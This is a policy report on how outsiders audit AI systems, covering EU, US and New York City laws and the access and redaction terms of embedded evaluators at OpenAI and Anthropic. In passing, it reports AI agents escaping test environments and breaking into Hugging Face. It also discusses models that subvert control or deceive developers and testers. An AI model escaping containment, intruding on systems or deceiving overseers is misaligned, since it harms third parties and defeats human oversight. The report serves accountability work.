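Researchers have asked for a safe harbour, meaning a promise that nobody will sue, prosecute or ban people who test systems in good faith and follow certain rules. Consumer Reports recommends legal safe harbours for particular kinds of audit, along with changes to computer-crime, contract and copyright law. In March 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed one for AI models, and hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support. They wanted companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts, since a ban can quickly end a study.

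Protection for American testers has grown piecemeal, and they still depend mostly on companies' goodwill. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the computer-crime law. The policy covers people looking for security flaws, so it does not clearly cover someone testing a hiring tool for bias, and it doesn't affect civil suits. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report security flaws, published a standard promise for AI testing that companies can choose to adopt. Congress has considered but not passed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would protect some research on social media.

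### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can use this right in two ways.

Researchers apply directly to the platform for data that is already public on it, such as posts and view counts. Universities and non-profits can both apply. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, say who funds them, and study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. The platform must give access without undue delay.

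Getting internal data takes longer. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, show that they can keep the data safe and promise to publish their results free of charge. They apply to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters, which is often Ireland. The regulator vets them and decides whether to order the platform to share the data.

The Commission adopted the detailed rules for this in July 2025, and they took effect on 29 October. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator has another 15 days to rule on the request. Someone who applied on the first day could have waited until late February 2026 for a decision, and until late March if the platform objected.

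Access to a platform's records could fill some of the gaps in outside tests. The records show what the platform's system recommended to whom, which test accounts cannot. Researchers could also ask about changes to a ranking algorithm, such as the emergency measures that Meta took around the 2020 US election, but they would have to know enough about a change to ask. Unlike the academics who worked with Meta around that election, they still could not change what users see.

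Enforcement has mostly concerned public data. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok made researchers go through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, for three breaches. One was obstructing researchers, partly through terms of service that banned them from scraping public posts. X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for breaking the same sort of ban in California. So X could try to enforce a contract term in one place and had to pay for it in another. (The €120 million also covered misleading account badges and a poor archive of advertisements, so it is not the price of obstructing research.)

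### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The employer or the tool's vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must not have helped build or run the tool, and must not have a financial interest in either company, though the audit fee does not count as such an interest. The auditor normally works from the employer's records or from the combined records of several employers.

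The main calculation that Local Law 144 requires is the impact ratio, the same comparison of pass rates used in the four-fifths rule. If a tool passes 50% of White men and 30% of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 0.6, below the 0.8 minimum in the four-fifths rule, which pymetrics promised to meet. But the law sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool.

The law requires auditors to check for bias by combinations of sex and race, which the pymetrics audit left out. It does not require them to check for bias by age or disability, or to check whether the tool picks good employees. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

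Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. In a study published in 2024, researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. No one can tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the city's rules only cover tools that replace human judgement or largely outweigh it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may be ignoring the law. Employers with bad audit results have the most reason to decide that their tools aren't covered.

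New York's state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied on complaints to find offenders and had received only two in two years. This approach was unlikely to work, because applicants who haven't been told about a tool don't know there is anything to complain about. Fines start at $500 and go up to $1,500 for each later violation, which is too little to matter to a large employer unless the city counts each day as a separate violation, as the law allows.

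Local Law 144 has therefore produced a few shallow audits. Because employers can in effect opt out, the law does not solve a problem that compulsory audits should in principle avoid, that only organisations with little to hide agree to be audited.

### The European Commission's power to examine AI models

The EU's AI Act goes much deeper than either of these laws, at least on paper. Its rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, apply wherever the developer is based. *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to evaluate a model on two grounds. The Office can check whether the developer is obeying the Act if the documents it has already requested are not enough. It can also investigate systemic risks from the most advanced models, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The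 Office can carry out the evaluation itself, or the Commission can appoint outside experts.

The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

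*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules for evaluations. The European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and this access can match or exceed what the company gives its own employees. It includes white-box access and some outside-the-box access, as described earlier. The company must not hamper the evaluation with technical or other restrictions.

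The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity. This partly addresses the problem of companies recognising an audit. The company always knows that an evaluation is coming, because the request for access has to state its purpose and reasons, but without logs it cannot study the questions and prepare for the next round. Evaluators who hold the weights can also run the model themselves, so nobody can replace its answers before the evaluators see them. They would still need to confirm that customers use a model with the same weights.

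Outside experts must be independent of AI companies. When choosing them, the Commission has to consider any contract they had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, staff or resources. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban might have been impractical, since the people with the most experience of testing advanced models often got it by working for the companies. Companies can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

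An evaluation has no fixed length, but the Commission sets a deadline for access in each case. If it then plans a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages. It has five years from the offence to impose the fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten in most cases. In an emergency, the Commission can act before it has opened proceedings, and can keep a model off the market because of an apparent breach. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the EU's Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

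CCIA Europe (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, told the Commission that its draft of these rules should better protect companies' right to defend themselves, the security of their models and legal certainty. The security concern is reasonable, because a copy of a model's weights would be very valuable to a thief or a rival. The final rules require experts to maintain confidentiality and have security measures in place, but an evaluation with full access will always carry some risk.

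The Commission may find these powers harder to use than to obtain. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The Commission's first formal step was a modest one, sending developers requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those with the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help it decide where to look.

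### External evaluators under the code of practice

The Commission's power is for cases where it has a reason to step in. For routine testing by outsiders, the EU relies on a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that deals with evaluators. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list, so they have to show in some other way that they comply.

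The safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits companies to having independent external evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to their own staff. An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the company financially or in its management and is free to reach its own conclusions. The company should give evaluators:

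- access to the model that is adequate for the test, including its activations and gradients where appropriate, and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as earlier test results and relevant training data;
- enough time, for which the code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases;
- enough computing power and engineering help.

The company must not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without their permission. This is the voluntary counterpart to the Commission's power to have logging switched off.

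A company can do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when it looks for qualified evaluators and fails to find any, for example after leaving a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. The second is when the new model is at least as safe as an older one whose risks the company considers acceptable. To show this, the company must find no new ways for the model to cause harm and no relevant differences in design, and the new model must score no higher than the old one on quick tests of its abilities. Few new flagship models would meet that last condition, since companies release them because they score higher, so this exception probably matters more for smaller and cheaper models.

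The larger weakness is the word "appropriate". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code never settles what access is appropriate in practice. They propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with little systemic risk |
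| 2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with much greater abilities |
| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

This is their reading of the code, and companies are not obliged to share it. Practice fell short of that reading when the code appeared. Charnock and colleagues report that two evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The Commission had no enforcement powers at that point. A company that allowed a week today could still argue that 20 days is only an example, but it would have to argue this to a regulator.

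Developers have extra time, until August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Whether an escaped test model counts as research

The first serious test of these powers concerns incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of the developers' own test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

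The Act itself may give the companies a defence. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If a model was still in development when it escaped, it may not have been a general-purpose model in the legal sense. In October, lawyers were already disputing how far the Act reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

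The people who spoke to Bloomberg gave the opposing argument that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act offers some support for this, because Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. That requirement would make little sense if everything before the sale were exempt. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission also treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run.

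One way to reconcile the two provisions is to read a company's duties as covering a model's development only if the company eventually releases it. The outcome could then depend on whether OpenAI and Anthropic put the models involved on the market. That would be slightly odd, because a model is just as dangerous to Hugging Face if it is never released.

The exemption could affect auditors' access as well as fines. The Commission's right to demand weights and employee-level access applies to general-purpose AI models as the Act defines them. If the exemption covers models that a company keeps for its own research, the Commission may have no right to examine them, however capable they are.

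### California's reporting law and the FRONTIER Act

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It gives outsiders no right to test a model. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a report stating how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, an area the EU's exemption may leave out.

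The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. As Goyal and colleagues note, the definition is so narrow that the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger it. An incident counts if:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
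- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

If an agent escaped and did $200 million of damage to a company's computers without hurting anybody, its developer would not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer as the last point describes. This limits what a regulator can learn about safety, just as an aviation regulator would learn much less if airlines only had to report crashes.

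The state keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Outsiders will then see how many incidents developers reported, but they will not have enough detail to check any of them.

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would go further. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and its sponsors include Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, so it might displace some of California's law. The sponsors' summary leaves out details that would determine how much an auditor could see.

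The FRONTIER Act has not become law. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containing models under test. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

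States and private litigants have gone to court. Lau and colleagues mention that Florida is trying to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A lawsuit, like a regulator, can force a company to hand over internal documents, but the court decides how much the public sees.

### What each law could expose

None of these laws would have given auditors access to the hospital records that exposed the bias in Impact Pro or the weakness of Epic's sepsis model. The laws cover online platforms, hiring tools in one city and the developers of advanced AI. Auditors of most other systems still need a willing deployer, a public records request or a court order.

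| Regime | Kind of access | Harms it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| US law since *Van Buren*, with no right of access | Public pages and, at some risk, test accounts | Harms visible in the output, such as discriminatory advertisements |
| Digital Services Act, public data | Posts and view counts, for researchers who apply to the platform | The spread of illegal content or election falsehoods |
| Digital Services Act, vetted researchers | Internal platform data, through a national regulator | What the system recommends to real users, and to which groups |
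| Local Law 144 | An employer's records, for an auditor whom the employer or vendor pays | Gaps in pass rates by sex and race, but not bad hiring decisions |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Up to the weights and employee-level access, for the Commission and its experts | Dangerous abilities, hidden behaviour and weak safeguards, possibly only in models that reach the market |
| EU code of practice | "Adequate" access for external evaluators, in companies that sign | Dangerous abilities, ideally before release |
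| SB 53 | Confidential reports to the state, with no testing by outsiders | Incidents that kill, injure or come close to catastrophe |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Independent audits and incident reports | Catastrophic risks at the largest developers, if Congress passes it |

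## What data-sharing agreements permit and forbid

When no law entitles an auditor to see a system, whoever holds the data sets the terms, usually in a written contract. Hospitals and universities call this contract a data-use agreement, while platforms and AI labs may call it a research agreement or a pilot. The clauses address much the same issues everywhere, and most exist for a good reason but can also keep some kind of finding from the public.

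The newest of these contracts are for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with some of its employees' access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving "employee-like access" in October 2026 to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots in November with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internals of models.

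### Which questions the auditor may ask

A hospital's data-use agreement normally covers one named project. Researchers with permission to test a sepsis score can't use the same files to check whether staff respond more slowly to some patients' alerts, unless the hospital amends the agreement. Usually nobody has asked the patients about the research, so it is reasonable to restrict the use of their records, but the restrictions also keep auditors from following up unexpected findings. A contract that limited the analysis to sex and nationality would have stopped Lighthouse Reports from discovering the bias against parents in Amsterdam's welfare model.

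Scope has caused the most open dispute at the AI labs. Apollo is looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that OpenAI said Apollo would assess:

- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
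- models have not attempted it during use inside the company;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months on these questions. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had intended to give and said that discussions were continuing.

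Both statements could be accurate if OpenAI meant to start small and widen the access later. But material from one part of one model's training could support only part of the first claim. It can't show what models did afterwards, when OpenAI's staff were using them. Nightingale, an AI safety group, concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. That conclusion seems right if Meinke's description is accurate and the scope stays as it is.

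The other pilots are narrower in scope. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If so, it may make the models safer, but it is hardly an audit that holds OpenAI to account.

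### What data the auditor gets, and in what form

In the United States, a hospital needs a legal basis for sharing patients' records, and the choice of basis affects what an audit can find. Under HIPAA, the federal privacy rule, a hospital can share identifiable records for research if the patients authorise it or if an ethics or privacy board waives that requirement. The board may grant a waiver when the risk to privacy is minimal and the research would be impracticable otherwise. A hospital can also hire an auditor as a contractor to check the quality of its care, which requires neither authorisation nor a waiver. But this route isn't meant for studies meant mainly to produce general knowledge, so it suits audits that stay private.

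Otherwise the hospital can remove identifying details in one of two main ways. It can de-identify the records, most simply by deleting 18 kinds of identifier, including every part of a date except the year. Or it can share a "limited data set", which leaves out names, street addresses and record numbers but can keep full dates and postcodes. A limited data set requires a data-use agreement that states who may use the data and for what. In the agreement, the researchers must promise to protect the data, report any misuse, hold their contractors to the same terms, and never identify or contact the patients.

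Epic's sepsis model looked accurate at Michigan until Kamran and colleagues excluded the scores generated after the first sign of treatment. An auditor who knew only the year of each blood culture could not have excluded those scores, unless the hospital had converted the times into intervals, such as hours since admission.

A limited data set omits names, so an auditor generally can't match its patients to a death register or to another hospital's files. If a patient gets a low risk score, goes home and dies a week later in a hospital across town, the score may look like a correct prediction in the first hospital's records.

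### Social Science One

The best-known attempt to write a fair agreement for sharing platform data is Social Science One, which Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up with Facebook in 2018. To give academics access to the company's data without giving the company control over the results, their plan divided the academics into two groups. A small commission would sign confidentiality agreements, learn what data Facebook held and choose the topics, but give up the right to publish from the data. Other researchers would apply for the data and publish without Facebook's approval. Charitable foundations, not Facebook, would pay for the research.

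The design deals well with payment and publication, but it left Facebook to produce the data. The company had promised a large dataset about links people shared on the site, and its lawyers and engineers spent many months working out how to release it without exposing anyone's private behaviour. In August 2019, the foundations threatened to withdraw unless the researchers got the data by the end of September. Facebook missed that deadline and released the full dataset, which covered about 38 million links, in February 2020. Researchers who had planned in 2018 to study recent elections had lost more than a year.

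Facebook had also added random noise to the counts, using differential privacy, the method that Zaccour and colleagues tested. Suppose, for illustration, that the noise has a standard deviation of 2,000 views and that 3,000 women in their late twenties saw a certain link. About a third of the time, the dataset would show fewer than 1,000 views or more than 5,000. But if a researcher adds up 10,000 such links, the true total is 30 million views and the noise has a standard deviation of 2,000 × √10,000 = 200,000, which is less than 1% of the total. The dataset would therefore be good for finding broad patterns but nearly useless for showing that one false story had reached one small group.

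Researchers could allow for the noise, but they didn't know that the dataset left out about half of Facebook's US users, those who had not engaged with enough political pages for the company to infer their leanings. Facebook admitted the omission in September 2021 and blamed a technical error, after Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the data did not match a report the company had published.

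This kind of error can do more damage than noise because a bigger sample does not reduce it. Suppose political links make up 10% of what the politically active half of users see and 2% of what the other half see, with both halves seeing the same number of links. The true average is 6%, but a dataset that leaves out the less active half gives 10%, however many links it includes. The researchers had received finished counts, not the underlying records, so they could not find the omission from the file alone. Finding it required a second figure from the same company. An agreement could require the company to supply some independent totals to check against, or let one trusted outsider inspect how it builds the dataset.

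According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to a handful of OpenAI's models and their "chains of thought", the reasoning models write out before answering. They can also review selected internal tests, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. If OpenAI selects those transcripts, Transluce will need to know how. Transluce can ask for more material, which OpenAI can refuse to provide. Transluce says it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The researchers who used the Facebook data could not have made such a list because they did not know what was missing.

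### Where the auditor works and whom it can talk to

Many holders of health data require researchers to work inside a secure computer system, and they check every table before it leaves. The agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, does not let researchers publish any count of patients between 1 and 10, because readers might identify a patient. The rule makes it difficult to report harm to small groups. If a hospital had eight Native American patients with sepsis and its sepsis alert missed seven of them, the auditor could publish neither number.

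Transluce's staff will work on site at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, using devices that OpenAI provides. This reduces the risk that someone steals a model or leaks a secret test, which later models might then learn from. It may also let OpenAI see what the evaluators are testing. The EU's code of practice asks companies not to store or analyse evaluators' tests without permission, but the terms Transluce has published don't mention this.

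Embedded evaluators can learn things from staff that aren't written down. An engineer might remember why the company dropped a test or which result surprised everyone. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

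The rule on confirmation has some justification, since people misremember things and an employee may know only part of the story. The rule on approval is harder to defend, because evaluators probably most need to hear from employees with awkward concerns, and those employees are the least likely to want the company involved. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, which helps if the evaluators already know whom to ask for. Anthropic instead encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

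### Who pays and who chooses the people

Most of these agreements deal with payment, the easiest conflict of interest to see. Pymetrics paid its auditors in full before it saw their findings. HIPAA generally stops hospitals from selling patients' data, though they can charge researchers for the cost of preparing it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and desks. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments either, although METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* notes that AI companies have given it free use of their models, including for its research and engineering.

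An evaluator that is barred from taking a company's money still isn't independent if it needs the company's permission for its next study. METR is unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally. METR says its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected its judgement calls. It did not object to redactions unless it had a fairly strong reason, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and many careful researchers would also leave out such claims, but readers can't tell whether it would have treated a flattering claim with the same caution.

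The hospital researchers had less of this problem when they studied the Epic and Optum scores, because their data came from the hospital and not from the company that had built the score. At an AI lab, the same company builds the model, holds the records and decides whether to invite the evaluator back.

Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is sensible because they will see unreleased models and might later work for a competitor. But a company could misuse such a clause to reject the person most likely to find a fault. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI refuses, and it would be useful if it also reported which team members OpenAI rejects.

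### Who sees the report first

Most agreements let the organisation providing the data read a report before publication. A data-sharing template used by many American universities gives the provider 30 days to check that a manuscript does not expose protected data, and lets it ask for up to 30 more to protect proprietary information. These terms let the provider delay publication but not change the conclusions.

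Some companies, such as pymetrics, also want time to fix problems. In September 2026, OpenAI listed seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit as soon as they read about it, but less sense for a finding about how a model tends to behave. A company could quickly train the model to pass the evaluator's test without changing what caused the behaviour, and then present the published finding as out of date.

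A company has much more control over an audit report if it can approve the report than if it can only read it before publication. METR says some of its earlier agreements with companies required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. The agreements for its early 2026 assessment did not, and the four companies received a courtesy draft one week before publication. However, METR let any company withdraw silently until that company had approved the use of its non-public information.

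Suppose ten companies join an assessment like this one, four turn out to have poor monitoring, and three of those four leave. The report will cover seven companies, one of which has poor monitoring, so a reader will think the problem affects 14% of companies when it affects 40%. METR names four participants, but because companies could leave silently, readers can't know whether there was a fifth. METR may have had to offer this option to get anyone to take part, which would be a fair reason for accepting it in a pilot.

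### What the organisation can remove

A redaction right lets the audited organisation remove material from the report before publication. How much it can remove depends on how the contract defines that material. In 2021, Princeton researchers turned down Facebook's data on the targeting of political advertisements because the contract let the company review their work and remove anything it considered confidential. The researchers thought this could include their findings.

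A hospital may have agreed to limit what it says about a product before an auditor arrives. Contracts for electronic health records used to contain clauses that discouraged hospitals from discussing a product's faults in public. Since 2020, federal rules have barred makers of certified records software from restricting most such communication. The rules don't cover firms that sell only risk scores, so those firms' contracts may still restrict what hospitals say.

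The contracts at AI labs define the material in different ways.

| Agreement | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR with four companies, early 2026 | Any non-public information about the company | METR noted redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Whether it considers a redaction justified |
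| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The Anthropic terms are the most tightly defined of these. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, quotes the company as saying it has no veto over publication. Anthropic can redact certain categories of information, including customers' data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. A fixed list is better than the phrase "non-public information", which covers almost everything an embedded evaluator sees.

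The wider wording was still in use in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, perhaps because METR had begun the work in August, before the new terms. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In the companion assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. The conclusion was still published, but readers can't check much of the evidence for it.

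METR has published a method for judging redactions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which concerns the model Claude Opus 4.6, it compared the full report with the public one and asked:

- how much Anthropic had redacted, and of what kind;
- whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons;
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's;
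- whether any redaction was material to a point on which METR disagreed with the report.

Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property and the fifth as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the fifth was partly about the company's own security. It thought part of one passage could have been published. It judged that publishing the redacted passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk.

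The last of the four tests is probably the most useful to readers, because a company can have an honest reason for every redaction and still remove a fact that would have changed readers' minds. METR could apply these tests only because it had the unredacted report. It did not review whether Anthropic should have published other information that the company had shared in private correspondence.

### Models that the public cannot use

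Under Transluce's agreement, its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about such models, which is a stricter limit than redaction. OpenAI has a commercial reason for this, since rivals could learn from a description of an unreleased model what the company is working on.

The clause covers internal models, which outsiders know least about. These may be more capable than the models a lab sells, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer had escaped from test environments, not from a product. Suppose Transluce finds that a released model deceives its testers in 1% of trials and an internal one in 10%. The clause would allow it to publish only the first figure, and readers might reasonably but wrongly assume that the problem was small in all the company's models.

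Transluce will give the complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has influence over the company, so this is very useful if it acts on the findings, but the public won't be able to tell whether it had reason to act.

### What the auditor can say about its own limits

Apollo uses the term "meta-transparency" for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. A clause granting this right can keep readers from mistaking a restricted audit for a thorough one, though it can't supply the missing facts. It also gives the company more reason to avoid restrictions, since the company has to consider how a refusal will look in the report.

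In its early 2026 assessment, METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that readers got no specific notice of these. Apollo has the right to explain how redactions affect readers' ability to judge its conclusions. This is more useful, because evidence can matter to readers even when the evaluator's conclusion doesn't depend on it.

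Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access, independence and transparency. If evaluators all report on the same points, readers can compare agreements and notice when a condition is missing. Today they have to piece this together from announcements that cover different things. But no company has to meet the standard, and an evaluator could satisfy every minimum and still have too little access to answer the question it was given.

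Apollo's public complaint in December was an early test of whether evaluators can speak about their limits while the work is under way. OpenAI said it was disappointed at an "attempt to influence decision making" during discussions. Negotiations are easier in private, so the company's annoyance is understandable. But if Apollo had waited four months for its final report, the public would have spent that time believing the pilot covered all four claims.

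### Who settles disputes

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also take concerns to the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the board of the foundation behind OpenAI. No outsider has the final say, whereas under the EU's Digital Services Act a national regulator decides the matter if a platform objects to a vetted researcher's request.

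A hospital's main sanction is to end the agreement, after which the researchers normally have to return or destroy the data. They may also have to do this when the project finishes. This protects patients from forgotten copies of their records, but it can leave the researchers unable to answer a critic who doubts their results. Others could find ProPublica's mistake about reoffenders in the COMPAS data because ProPublica had published the data. A better clause would have the hospital keep a locked copy for a few years so that someone could repeat the analysis.

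### Employee-level access

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Anthropic had made a similar pledge, and has since given six people from METR company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is somewhat generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose its regulator or ask it to leave.

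OpenAI's pilots offer less access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, before the December dispute, Apollo had said the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

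OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI and Transluce have also agreed to aim for a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment.

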